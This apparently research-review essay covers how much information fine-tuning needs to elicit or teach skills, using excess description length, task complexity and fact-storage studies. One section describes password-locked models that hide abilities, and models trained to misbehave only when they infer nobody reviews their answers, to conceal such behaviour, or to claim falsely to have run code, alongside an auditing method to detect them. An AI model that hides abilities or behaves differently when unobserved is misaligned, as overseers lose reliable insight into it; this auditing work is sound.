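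The results of Maini and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to avoid harmful behaviour from text that describes and condemns it, without exposure to abuse itself. When they added harmful documents rewritten to explain the harm to the strictly filtered data, compliance after the maths training fell from 43.8% to 33.6%. Adding conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1%, and adding essays on the ethics of such requests lowered it to 20.0%.

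This explanation also assumes that the filtered model can still produce a toxic tone, since otherwise it would have nothing to avoid. Filtering may damage the model's ability to recognise the tone while leaving its ability to produce it mostly intact.

The two accounts do conflict about the test in the appendix to *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering might have made compliance harder to restore and refusal shallower, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Repeating the test on models without refusal training would help separate these effects. O'Brien and colleagues accept the exposure account only for propensities such as toxicity.

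### Slurs and coded terms

Some toxic language depends on facts that a model can't work out just from knowing how to sound contemptuous. To use a slur, a model must have seen the word and learned which group it refers to. The same is true of coded terms, in-jokes and allusions to events that matter to one group.

Suppose fans of one marching band call fans of a rival band "spoons" after a mishap at a parade. A model trained without examples of this usage can use the word and write in a sneering tone, but it hasn't learned to connect "spoons" with the rival band. If it assigns equal probability to about 4,000 nouns, learning the connection takes 12 bits. If a forum uses 50 such terms, learning them all takes 600 bits, about 90 times the 6.6 extra bits needed to learn the tone after filtering.

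Filtering should therefore work better on this vocabulary than on the tone, though unevenly. Banned-word lists catch well-known slurs most easily, but dictionaries and court reports also explain them. A coded term such as "spoons" passes a word list because it looks harmless, and is removed only if the filter rejects the whole post for some other reason.

Li and colleagues found limited evidence about vocabulary by listing the 50 tokens closest to the direction their classifier used for toxicity. About 6 were toxic in the clean model, compared with about 11 in the model trained with 25% 4chan text. The clean model may have learned fewer toxic words, or it may have learned them but associate them less strongly with toxicity.

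We can't settle this with toxicity scores, because a generic insult can score as high as one that depends on local knowledge. Asking models what particular terms mean would be a better test. If the bit count is right, a filtered model fine-tuned on a few hundred posts from the band forum should sound bitter almost at once, but it will learn who the spoons are only if some of those posts make it clear.

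## Skills a model already has and skills it must be taught

Fine-tuning a model on posts from the band forum would raise its scores for sneering and for knowing who the spoons are. The model could already sneer but had to be told who the spoons are, and the scores would not show this difference. Donoway and colleagues call the first process elicitation and the second teaching. A developer deciding whether to release a model would want to know which of these a dangerous skill would require, because elicitation may need only a handful of examples.

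Researchers can be sure that a model has a hidden ability if they hid it themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to fully restore a locked ability without the password. Training on one locked ability could also unlock others, even ones locked with a different password. Demonstrations of one task contain little information about how to do another, so the models must have kept those other abilities.

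Nobody knows in advance which abilities an ordinary model has. Donoway and colleagues designed excess description length (EDL) to find this out from the training run, by counting the bits of information the model learns from its data.

### Counting bits during training

Suppose the bakers of an invented town set an oven dial, numbered 1 to 16, by the weight of the loaf. Their convention allows two positions for each weight, and each baker picks one at random. Someone fine-tunes a model on five loaves, one at a time. For each loaf, the model predicts the dial position from the weight before it trains on the right answer.

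The table shows how many bits the right answer takes in three cases. In the first, the model has already learned the conventions of eight towns and only has to identify which one applies. In the second, the model has learned no conventions. In the third, the bakers ignore the weight and turn the dial at random.

| Bits for the right answer | Knows eight conventions | Knows none | Random dial |
|---|---|---|---|
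| Loaf 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Loaf 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Loaf 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Loaf 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Loaf 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| Five new loaves after training | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| EDL | 3 | 9 | 0 |

Every case starts at 4 bits, because all 16 positions look equally likely. A model that has learned the right convention still needs 1 bit per loaf, since it can't predict which of the two positions a baker will pick.

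This procedure, in which the model encodes each answer before training on it, goes by the name of prequential coding, from "predictive" and "sequential". The total is the prequential minimum description length, or MDL:

$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the weight of loaf $i$, $y_i$ is its dial position, and $p_{i-1}$ stands for the model's predictions after training on the loaves before loaf $i$.

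Donoway and colleagues explain the total with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of the model and agree on every detail of the training. Both have the five weights, but only Alice has the dial positions. She could send Bob her finished model, but that might mean sending billions of numbers. Instead, she uses the model's current predictions to encode the first position, which takes 4 bits. Bob decodes it with his copy, and both train on it, so their copies stay identical. They repeat this for the other four loaves. At the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, and she has sent 14 bits in total if the model knew no conventions at the start.

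Some of those 14 bits only recorded which of two positions a baker happened to pick, which won't help with another loaf. To remove them, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}$$

$L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average number of bits per example on a test set. For the model that knew no conventions, EDL is $14 - 5 \times 1 = 9$ bits. Adding up how many bits each example took above the finished model's average gives the same total, $3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 9$.

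The model that started with eight conventions and the model that started with none both needed 4 bits per loaf before training and 1 bit after it. An ordinary before-and-after test therefore can't distinguish them, although their EDL differs by a factor of three.

Real training usually goes through the data several times. MDL counts only the first pass, while $L_{\text{test}}$ is measured on the finished model. Later passes that improve the model therefore raise EDL. Alice sends nothing more during these passes, but Bob learns more from the answers he already has. If training goes on so long that the model gets worse at new examples, EDL can become negative.

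### How much one example can settle

The 3 bits in the table are the uncertainty among eight equally likely conventions, $\log_2 8 = 3$. The first loaf removed all of it because each convention gave a different pair of positions for that weight. A badly chosen loaf would have removed less uncertainty. If four of the conventions gave positions 5 and 6 and the other four gave 11 and 12, the answer would have removed 1 bit and left four conventions possible.

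Donoway and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no answer, which has at most 1 bit of entropy, can remove $\log_2 m$ bits of uncertainty if only one of $m$ rules agrees with it. This can happen, but then the answer also carries more than 1 bit. If only one of 1,024 rules predicts "yes", a model that finds all the rules equally likely gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024. Encoding that answer takes 10 bits, exactly the uncertainty it removes. Far more often the answer will be "no", which eliminates only one rule and carries about a thousandth of a bit.

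An answer can't reduce uncertainty by more than its own entropy, averaged over both outcomes. Donoway and colleagues write as if it could, and the two conditions in their formal statement can both hold only when there are as many possible answers as rules.

The part of the argument that still holds is enough to explain elicitation. A demonstration used in fine-tuning is often a whole paragraph, so it can carry dozens of bits and identify which of many millions of rules applies. The saving then recurs with every new example, as it does with academic prose in Zhang and Wu's abstracts, so a tiny amount of information can greatly improve a test score.

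### Facts that a model must see one by one

All the loaves follow one convention, so a model can predict the rest after seeing a few. Independent facts can't be predicted from one another, so EDL counts them only if they appear again in the test. Suppose a model memorises half of an invented phone book, at about 33 bits per number, and the test uses the other half. The model may have memorised thousands of bits, but they don't help it predict the other numbers. EDL is therefore near zero, as it was when the bakers turned the dial at random.

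Donoway and colleagues also work out the case in which the training and test questions draw on the same $K$ facts, each worth $\Delta$ bits. They assume that the model learns a fact the first time it sees it. After $n$ random examples, with $u = n/K$, the expected EDL is

$$\text{EDL} \approx K\Delta\left[1-(1+u)e^{-u}\right]$$

The part in brackets rises from 0 to 1, so EDL eventually reaches $K\Delta$, the total for all the facts. The next table applies the formula to the imaginary field of 20,000 facts worth 10 bits each.

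| Examples | Facts seen | Bits in those facts | EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 19,000 | 940 | 0.5 |
| 20,000 | 12,600 | 126,000 | 53,000 | 2.6 |
| 36,000 | 16,700 | 167,000 | 107,000 | 3.0 |
| 210,000 | Nearly all | 200,000 | 200,000 | 1.0 |

After 2,000 examples the model has learned about 1,900 facts, or 19,000 bits, which would be enough for someone who wanted only those facts. But EDL is only 940 bits, because the model still fails about nine in ten test questions and the formula subtracts the remaining test loss once for every training example. EDL can therefore badly understate what a model learns early in teaching.

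EDL per example rises until the model has seen about 1.8 examples per fact, then falls as more of the examples repeat old facts. This peak comes well before full coverage, which takes about ten examples per fact here. With elicitation, EDL per example falls from the start. The model that knew eight conventions absorbed 3 bits from the first loaf and nothing afterwards, so its EDL per example goes from 3 to 1.5 to 1. Donoway and colleagues propose this difference as a test. Training is mostly eliciting if EDL per example falls from the start, and teaching if it rises first.

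Answer format complicates the test. Suppose every answer in the training data begins "The right position is". A model learns those words within a few examples, and the resulting drop in loss can look like progress on the task. Format contributes a fixed number of bits, so its contribution per example shrinks as the dataset grows, while the contribution from the facts is still rising. EDL per example may therefore dip before it climbs, even when the model is being taught. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the bits in the answer itself, here the dial position without the words around it.

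### Changing what the model knows beforehand

*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measures EDL in real models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level of performance. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough to bring out a large part of a model's best performance.

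An easy task might need few bits whether or not the model already knew it, so comparing different tasks can't isolate the effect of prior knowledge. Researchers can isolate it by keeping the task fixed and changing what the model already knows. Donoway and colleagues summarise such an experiment from a companion study of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with up to 14 billion weights. Teaching a model multiplication in advance, using operator notation, turned a later teaching task into an elicitation task and lowered its information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When the researchers shuffled the answers at random, EDL fell almost to zero, so it doesn't just reflect the effort of training.

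This is good evidence that prior knowledge makes a skill easier to bring out. It is weaker evidence about how hard facts are to teach, because multiplication follows rules that cover any number of cases. Teaching a model 20,000 unrelated facts would be a closer test of the claim.

Many fine-tuning runs probably both elicit skills a model already has and teach it new ones. *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes methods in which a model labels the training questions itself, using its own earlier answers as examples and keeping the answers logically consistent. Nobody supplies the correct answers, so nearly all of any improvement must come from what the model already has. With about 2,000 examples, repeated fine-tuning on these labels recovered 91% to 99% of the improvement that correct labels produced. With about 30,000 examples,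 correct labels had a larger advantage, probably because the larger dataset also taught the models something new.

### How few parameters elicitation needs

Limiting how many of a model's weights can change also limits how much information it can absorb. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), by a larger team that included the EDL paper's four authors, used this approach. The team trained only a randomly chosen set of weights, then measured how far this closed the performance gap between the untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one. For example, if the untuned model scores 40 and full fine-tuning reaches 80, a score of 60 closes half the gap.

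Training only 10 to 100 weights closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. A logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of weights trained and the share of the gap closed. The pattern held across model families, sizes and task formats, and in models trained to reason at length.

A weight stored at 32-bit precision can hold at most 32 bits, so 100 weights can hold at most 3,200. That is too few to store the field of 20,000 facts, which needs roughly 200,000 bits. But 10,000 weights could hold up to 320,000 bits, so the 95% figure alone doesn't rule out that the models were also learning new facts.

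Training a small number of weights can still require a large dataset. Finding the right values for 100 weights might take thousands of examples. The number of trained weights limits what the training can store, but it doesn't determine how much data someone needs to restore an ability.

*Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) found a similar pattern in a very small model, BERT-tiny. The researchers let training move 413,314 of its weights, but only along a limited number of random directions. The pretrained model could learn to classify the sentiment of film reviews with roughly 1,800 to 2,600 directions, or about 0.5% of the number of weights. Small networks trained from scratch on other tasks needed 14% to 32%. The researchers caution that this isn't a controlled comparison, because the models, tasks and training all differed.

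Donoway and colleagues also report how many bits per trainable parameter an adapter can absorb before it falls behind full fine-tuning. In teaching, the limit was above 1 bit per parameter, which is consistent with the rough estimate for Zhang and Wu's adapters. In elicitation, it was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits. If storage alone set the limit, it should be about the same in both cases, so something else probably holds small adapters back in elicitation, perhaps having too few ways to move the model in the right direction. Donoway and colleagues leave the reason for the limits open.

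### Looking for behaviours a model already has

If a model needs fewer parameters to learn a behaviour it already partly has, then limiting the parameters that can change should reveal such behaviours. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used this idea to audit models in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They fine-tune a model on examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a random fraction of the adapter's weights change. They then divide the model's score for the behaviour by its score after training the whole adapter. A ratio near 1 suggests that the model was already inclined to behave that way.

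To test the method, they trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. For example, one validated faulty reasoning and another left out obvious risks. Each had a control model that always behaved well. Ten prompting attacks couldn't distinguish the misbehaving models from their controls, with 100 answers from each model per attack.

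Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on 450 blatant examples of the relevant behaviour, none of which mentioned oversight. When they trained 5% of the parameters, every misbehaving model took up its behaviour more strongly than its control did. When they trained too few, the models learned nothing, and when they trained too many, the controls learned the behaviour as strongly as the misbehaving models.

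The examples didn't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. Kane and colleagues tested seven models that other researchers had built from Qwen3-14B and trained not to disclose their hidden behaviours. Two hundred examples on a related topic were enough to distinguish each model from the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the adapter could change. However, Kane's team had selected models that clearly showed their hidden behaviour to begin with.

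The method also identified a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the adapter produced 64% of the full adapter's effect for the false claims about code, but none for the other two behaviours.

A test on Gemma 3 27B shows that the method measures tendencies as well as abilities. The model tends to express distress in long conversations, and training 5% of the adapter elicited this behavior about as strongly as training all of it. Teaching the model to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in almost every sentence, required training at least 25% of the adapter. Gemma can already write Greek and talk about birds, so it lacked only the tendency to do so unprompted.

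The fraction of parameters that a behaviour needs probably doesn't directly measure its missing bits. In the mixture picture, the model already has registers for both distress and unprompted Greek, and Greek has a lower weight. But a register a thousand times rarer needs only about 10 more bits, which seems too few to explain a fivefold difference in parameters.

Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour. An auditor needs examples of a behaviour before looking for it, and a positive result doesn't show what triggers the behaviour. Donoway also co-authored this paper, so much of the evidence on measuring elicitation comes from overlapping teams.

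### Limits of excess description length

EDL depends on the training procedure. If someone used a tenth of the learning rate to train the model that knew no conventions, it would improve more slowly, and Alice would have to send more bits for the later loaves. With enough extra passes through the data, the model could still end up just as good, but its EDL would be higher even though it started out lacking the same convention. A high EDL can therefore mean that a lot of information was missing or that the model learned inefficiently. Conditional task complexity, the length of the shortest program that adapts a model to a task, isn't tied to one training procedure.

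EDL also measures better prediction whatever its source, so a model that has picked up word associations can have the same EDL as one that has learned facts it can use. The formula includes the finished model's test loss, so nobody can calculate EDL until the training is done. A developer can measure what a model absorbed during one attack, but can't predict from that figure alone how much training a better-designed attack would need.

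EDL's most serious weakness for harmful knowledge may be that $L_{\text{test}}$ is an average. Donoway and colleagues show that if a rule saves $\Delta$ bits on a fraction $\pi$ of the test questions, learning it lowers the average loss by only $\pi\Delta$. Suppose lantern bread always fails without one oven setting, and only one baking question in 10,000 is about that setting. Learning it might save 10 bits on that question but would lower the average loss by only 0.001 bits. The EDL for baking as a whole would barely change, even though the model had gone from useless to useful for anyone making lantern bread. A test set limited to lantern bread would show the change clearly, but its designer has to know in advance which facts matter.

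## The shortest program that adapts a model to a task

Unlike excess description length, conditional task complexity doesn't depend on a particular training run. Vergara-Browne and colleagues designed it to settle a dispute about what models learn after pretraining.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means fitting a model to its users or to a task. If they are right, an assistant's manner is one more style for the model to select, like pirate speech, and a small dataset should be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They therefore collected 1,000 prompts with answers in one consistent, helpful style.

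Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that style and formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, while scores on maths and multi-step questions kept rising with more data. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, counted knowledge as superficial only if a model could gain it by adjusting its output layer, which turns internal activity into token predictions. On average, adjusting this layer recovered 58% of alignment's improvement on maths and 78% of its improvement on a test of truthfulness.

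These papers disagree partly because they measure different things. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wanted a single unit for measuring small datasets, small weight changes and clever prompts.

### Defining the length

A task $T$, in their definition, consists of inputs, how often each one comes up, and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches that score:

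$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

Conditional task complexity is the same minimum when the program may also use a model's weights, $\theta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

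Suppose the task is to give any of the 40 settings for lantern bread, with a target accuracy of 100%. Without a model, the program must contain the whole recipe, which takes 160 bits plus a little code. If a model has already learned 20 of the settings, the program needs only the other 80 bits, so the model contains about 80 bits of information on the task. With a target of 50%, the program would need to add almost nothing to this model.

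In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks are complex on their own but take only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also suggest using $I(T_\delta;\theta)$ to judge whether releasing a model's weights is safe, because releasing a model that contains little information about a dangerous task doesn't make the task much easier. But a model can't contain more information about a task than the task requires, so a model with a low value may still contain everything someone needs. For example, a model that supplies the entire lantern bread recipe contains only about 160 bits about it.

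### Finding programs that work

Nobody can compute these lengths in general. Proving that a program is the shortest requires showing that every shorter program fails. Some of those programs never finish running, and no general procedure can distinguish them from programs that are just slow. A working program therefore gives only an upper bound on the shortest length.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues built their programs in three ways:

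- **Compressed data.** The program contains training examples, compressed in the same way as Alice's message to Bob, except that it must contain the questions as well as the answers. Unlike EDL, its length also includes bits that the finished model would still need for new examples.
- **Small adapters.** The program contains the weights of a low-rank adapter, usually at 16 bits each.
- **Compressed prompts.** The program places a few examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, before each question.

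The program's length includes the Python script but not the libraries the script calls. Using another programming language would change every length by at most a fixed amount, but even a few thousand bits would matter for the shortest programs.

The researchers tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, which have about 3, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each model had finished only the first stage of pretraining. The tasks were solving GSM8K maths problems, translating English to French, and following instructions with rules that a computer can check, such as writing only in lowercase. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference, from 0 to 100.

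| Model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B | Maths | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B | Maths | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B | Maths | 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6% (its best) |
| SmolLM3 3B | Maths | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% (its best) |
| Olmo3 7B | Translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo3 7B | Instructions | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5% (its best) |
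| SmolLM3 3B | Instructions | Just over 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) | 49.6% (its best) |

Before adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems, and Olmo3 7B scored 22.63 on translation. The two shortest programs in the table therefore made a large difference with about 500 bytes each. Most of each program was probably code. The script for a prompting program takes 3,704 bits, so if these programs were prompts, as the shortest ones mostly were, the prompts added only about 650 bits for maths and 290 for translation.

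Pretraining had supplied nearly all of the skill. With randomly initialised weights, Olmo3 7B never scored above 1.1% on maths, whatever program the researchers tried. Training only the output layer of the pretrained model, as Chen and colleagues had done, gave programs that were neither short nor accurate.

The researchers repeated the maths and instruction tests on the two smaller models after post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. SmolLM3's best maths score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little improvement in either model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe this length as less than a kilobyte, though 10,000 bits is 1,250 bytes. Post-training had already put most of the needed information into the weights. For SmolLM3, that information came from about 150 gigabytes of text, which included training data for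 both tests. This may explain part of the drop in the program length needed.

### When a skill looks longer than a field of facts

These lengths are hard to reconcile with the missing-information claim. The 151-kilobyte program that adapts Olmo3 32B to school maths is six times as long as the 25 kilobytes needed for the invented field of 20,000 facts. If pretrained models already have most of what they need for school maths, bringing out that skill should take less information than teaching a large body of facts, but the measured lengths alone don't show this.

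The difficulty doesn't apply to tone, which none of the three tasks measures. A prompt asking for pirate speech would probably add a few dozen bits to the script, far fewer than either the maths program or the facts would.

For skills, the measured lengths are only upper bounds, and at least one of them is very loose. The 6.2-gigabyte program, or about 50 billion bits, is roughly the size of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, so it almost certainly contains the entire fine-tuned model. But the researchers put the whole maths training set at only 30 million bits. A program containing that data and the training recipe could rebuild the same model if the training run is exactly repeatable. It would take about 4 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the reported length.

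In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) show how much such bounds depend on the compression method. They looked for the smallest compressed adapter that kept at least 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning. In one test, at about one bit per weight, simple rounding kept 86% of the improvement, while a more elaborate method kept only 3% even though it reproduced the weights more accurately. With the number of training steps fixed, the smallest adapter grew as the training data contained more distinct examples, as the claim predicts. The same datasets needed different numbers of bits for different base models, and their ranking by bits needed also changed.

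Other research has found much shorter programs for school maths. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. These numbers determine how much of each of several fixed random matrices goes into a small change to the model's weights. A complete program would also need the code for this, probably about a kilobyte, but its total size would still be far below 25 kilobytes.

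Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem and receives a reward if its final answer is right. When they trained the same 13 numbers on worked solutions instead, the model reached only 83%. They suggest that worked solutions make a model learn incidental wording as well as whatever helps it solve the problem. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built all their programs from examples, so their bounds probably include some information about incidental wording.

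The 26-byte result doesn't lower the bound for Olmo3 32B. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been post-trained and may have seen similar problems before. Part of the gain may come from the test's format, because in a different set-up the same model scored 88.2% untrained and 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. The improvement was clearer across six maths tests, where the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

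The 151 kilobytes also can't show that the skill needs more information than the invented facts, because it is an upper bound and a shorter program may exist. The 25 kilobytes for the facts is close to a lower bound, because the facts are random and independent by construction. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the counting argument for this. There are too few short programs to cover every possible list of facts, so fewer than one random list in a thousand can be shortened by even ten bits.

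This reply saves the claim but makes it hard to refute, since anyone can dismiss a long program as a loose upper bound. The best evidence against the claim would be a serious search that found nothing shorter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried combining compressed data with a few trained parameters, but this didn't give shorter programs. They couldn't tell whether their bounds were already tight or the method was poor.

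The comparison also depends on the target score. Storing 72.2% of the 20,000 facts takes about 144,000 bits, which is 33 times the length of the 4,358-bit maths program that scores 72.2%. Storing 78.4% takes about 157,000 bits, but the maths program that scores 78.4% is nearly eight times longer, at 1.2 million bits. Length rises in proportion to the score for independent facts, whereas in maths the first large gain takes far fewer bits than the next six points.

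Those last points may depend on things the model hadn't learned, so reaching them may involve teaching as well as elicitation. That would fit Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that accuracy keeps improving long after style has settled. But equal percentages don't make the tasks comparable. A model that solves 72% of maths problems is useful, whereas a lantern bread recipe with 72% of its settings right may produce only failed loaves. For a harmful task, the relevant length is that of the shortest program that reaches the score someone would need in practice.

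### Short programs that are expensive to find

A program's length doesn't include the search that produced it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, even if they trained on hundreds of thousands of examples to find it.

The 26-byte update shows how large this gap can be. Morris and colleagues went through GSM8K's 7,500 training problems three times, with four attempts per problem each time, so each run needed about 90,000 attempted solutions. They tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each, or nearly 1.9 million attempts for one size of update. Each reward carried at most one bit, so a single run used up to 90,000 bits of feedback to choose 208 bits of weights.

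A blind search would have taken far more computation than training. *The program is still there* (2026) describes Levin search, which runs all possible programs side by side and gives shorter ones more of the computing time. Finding a program of $|p|$ bits that runs for $t(p)$ steps takes about $2^{|p|}\,t(p)$ steps. For a 208-bit program, $2^{|p|}$ is a 63-digit number. Training avoids such a search because the model's partial successes show which way to move the weights.

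Sometimes the easiest way to find a short program is to find a much longer one first. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the researchers trained a large teacher model with reinforcement learning, then trained a tiny adapter to imitate it and compressed the result. On maths, this gave about 10% higher rewards than training the tiny adapter directly for the same number of steps. The length of the final program doesn't account for training the teacher.

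A short program can also require a lot of computation to run. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a system that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games and the training algorithm are short, so a short program could in principle recreate AlphaZero, but it would have to repeat the enormous amount of computation used in training.

For skills like these, computation can replace missing information if a computer can check the results, but running a model for longer won't reveal the settings for lantern bread.

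## The cost of writing new facts into a model

Someone who has all the missing facts, such as the full recipe for lantern bread, still has to train them into the model. Experiments with invented facts give a rough idea of how much training each bit needs, but the amount varies widely even when the number of missing bits stays the same.

### Storage space and repetition

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) measured how many bits of factual knowledge a model can store. They trained small models from scratch on short biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer.

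Each person's details come to 47.6 bits. The birth city, one of 200, accounts for 7.6 of these. The biographies also mention the city where the person works, but this adds no bits because the employer determines it. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model had stored by how well it predicted the names and details, ignoring phrases such as "was born on". If a trained model still needs 7.6 bits to predict a person's details, it has stored the other 40.

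With enough training, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. The imaginary field of 20,000 facts, at 200,000 bits, would take up about 1/70,000 of that space. Even an adapter with 2.8 million trainable numbers, like the smallest one Zhang and Wu used to teach style, could hold the field many times over. Space should therefore seldom limit a fine-tune, unless the adapter is tiny or there are hundreds of thousands of facts. However, the models that stored 2 bits per weight had nothing else to store, and in a pretrained model new facts may displace old ones.

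Repetition is more likely to be the limit. To store 2 bits per weight, the models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in different wording. With 100 exposures they stored about 1 bit per weight. A biography is roughly 70 tokens long, so 1,000 exposures take about 1,500 tokens of training for each bit in the data, and 100 exposures take about 150. These figures aren't minimums, because the models were filled to capacity, and a model with room to spare may need fewer exposures. But they do suggest that storing each bit takes more training as a model fills up, since doubling the bits per weight took ten times as many exposures.

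How much knowledge a model stores also depends on the other text in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven of every eight training tokens were junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. When a special token was added to the start of every useful text, the models stored about ten times as much from the same number of exposures, or half as much as without the junk, even though the token contained no information about the people the facts described.

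### Articles, questions and numbers

*From Style to Facts*, the source of the 5-bit estimate for a tone, used fine-tuning instead. The researchers trained low-rank adapters on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two Google models from 2024.

They first rewrote 1,500 short chatbot conversations in ten tones, including sarcastic, melancholic and sycophantic. For each tone, they fine-tuned three copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro on about 600 conversations. Another model then matched ten answers to the ten tones with 96.3% accuracy. Random matching would average 10%, although the paper gives this figure as 30%.

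The same model was fine-tuned on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, all describing events after its training data ended. It then correctly answered only 11% of questions about those events.

The two tests differ in more than the number of bits, so this result may support the missing-information claim less strongly than it seems to. The tone models were trained on conversations and tested on more conversations, while the other models were trained on articles and tested on exam questions, often about exact figures.

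To separate these factors, the researchers fine-tuned nearly 700 more models on 20, 200 or 4,000 facts each. The facts were about real things, invented things or a persona for the model to adopt. Some were numerical, such as how many yellow cards a referee had issued, some were categorical, such as which fossils occur together, and some were emotional, such as how a baker feels when her dough rises. The training text came in five formats, including question-and-answer pairs, encyclopedia-style articles and worked reasoning, with about 10,000 characters per fact in each. The researchers then ran six kinds of test on every model.

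For sets of 20 facts, accuracy was highest when models were trained on questions and answers and then tested with questions. Question-and-answer training even beat article training at filling in blanks in articles. Models trained on articles did relatively badly on every test, especially direct questions.

The researchers suspect this happens because a model trained on articles has trouble retrieving a fact without the text that came before it. The amount of text can't be the cause, since it was the same in both formats. Repetition probably isn't either. A dataset for 20 facts contained about 777 question-and-answer pairs or 100 articles. A pair usually covers one fact, whereas a sample article in the paper covers more than a dozen, so the articles may well have mentioned each fact more often.

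Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, also found that the training task affects how much models retain when the factual content stays the same. Models retained 48% of the knowledge after training on tasks such as answering questions and filling in blanks, compared with 17% after translation and 20% after converting text into structured data.

In *From Style to Facts*, numerical facts were harder to learn than categorical ones, especially from articles. The models nearly always gave a number of about the right size but often got the exact value wrong. For example, one answered 912 donors instead of 578. The researchers had no convincing explanation. They matched the number of facts but didn't measure the bits in each, so the numbers may contain more missing information. An unknown three-digit number takes almost 10 bits to specify, while a categorical answer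 may be one of a few plausible options and so take fewer bits. Measuring the code length of every answer before training would show how much of the gap this difference explains.

The models also struggled to use their new facts as steps in longer reasoning, even after training on similar problems. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Knowing–Using Gap" and reports that models become able to use a fact some time after memorising it. Training a model to reason with a fact may therefore take longer than training it only to recite the fact.

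Finally, accuracy fell roughly as a power law as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the researchers increased the training text in proportion. They ran each of the larger experiments only once, so the shape of the curve is uncertain. But if the trend holds, doubling the missing bits more than doubles the training needed to reach the same accuracy.

### Tone and fact on one scale

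*From Style to Facts* argues that customising a model and giving it new knowledge differ only by degree. A model can learn to write British English, then to write as a British person, then as an England player at the World Cup, and finally as a player whose team has just won. By then it has learned who won the World Cup, though no single step marks the change from teaching style to teaching a fact.

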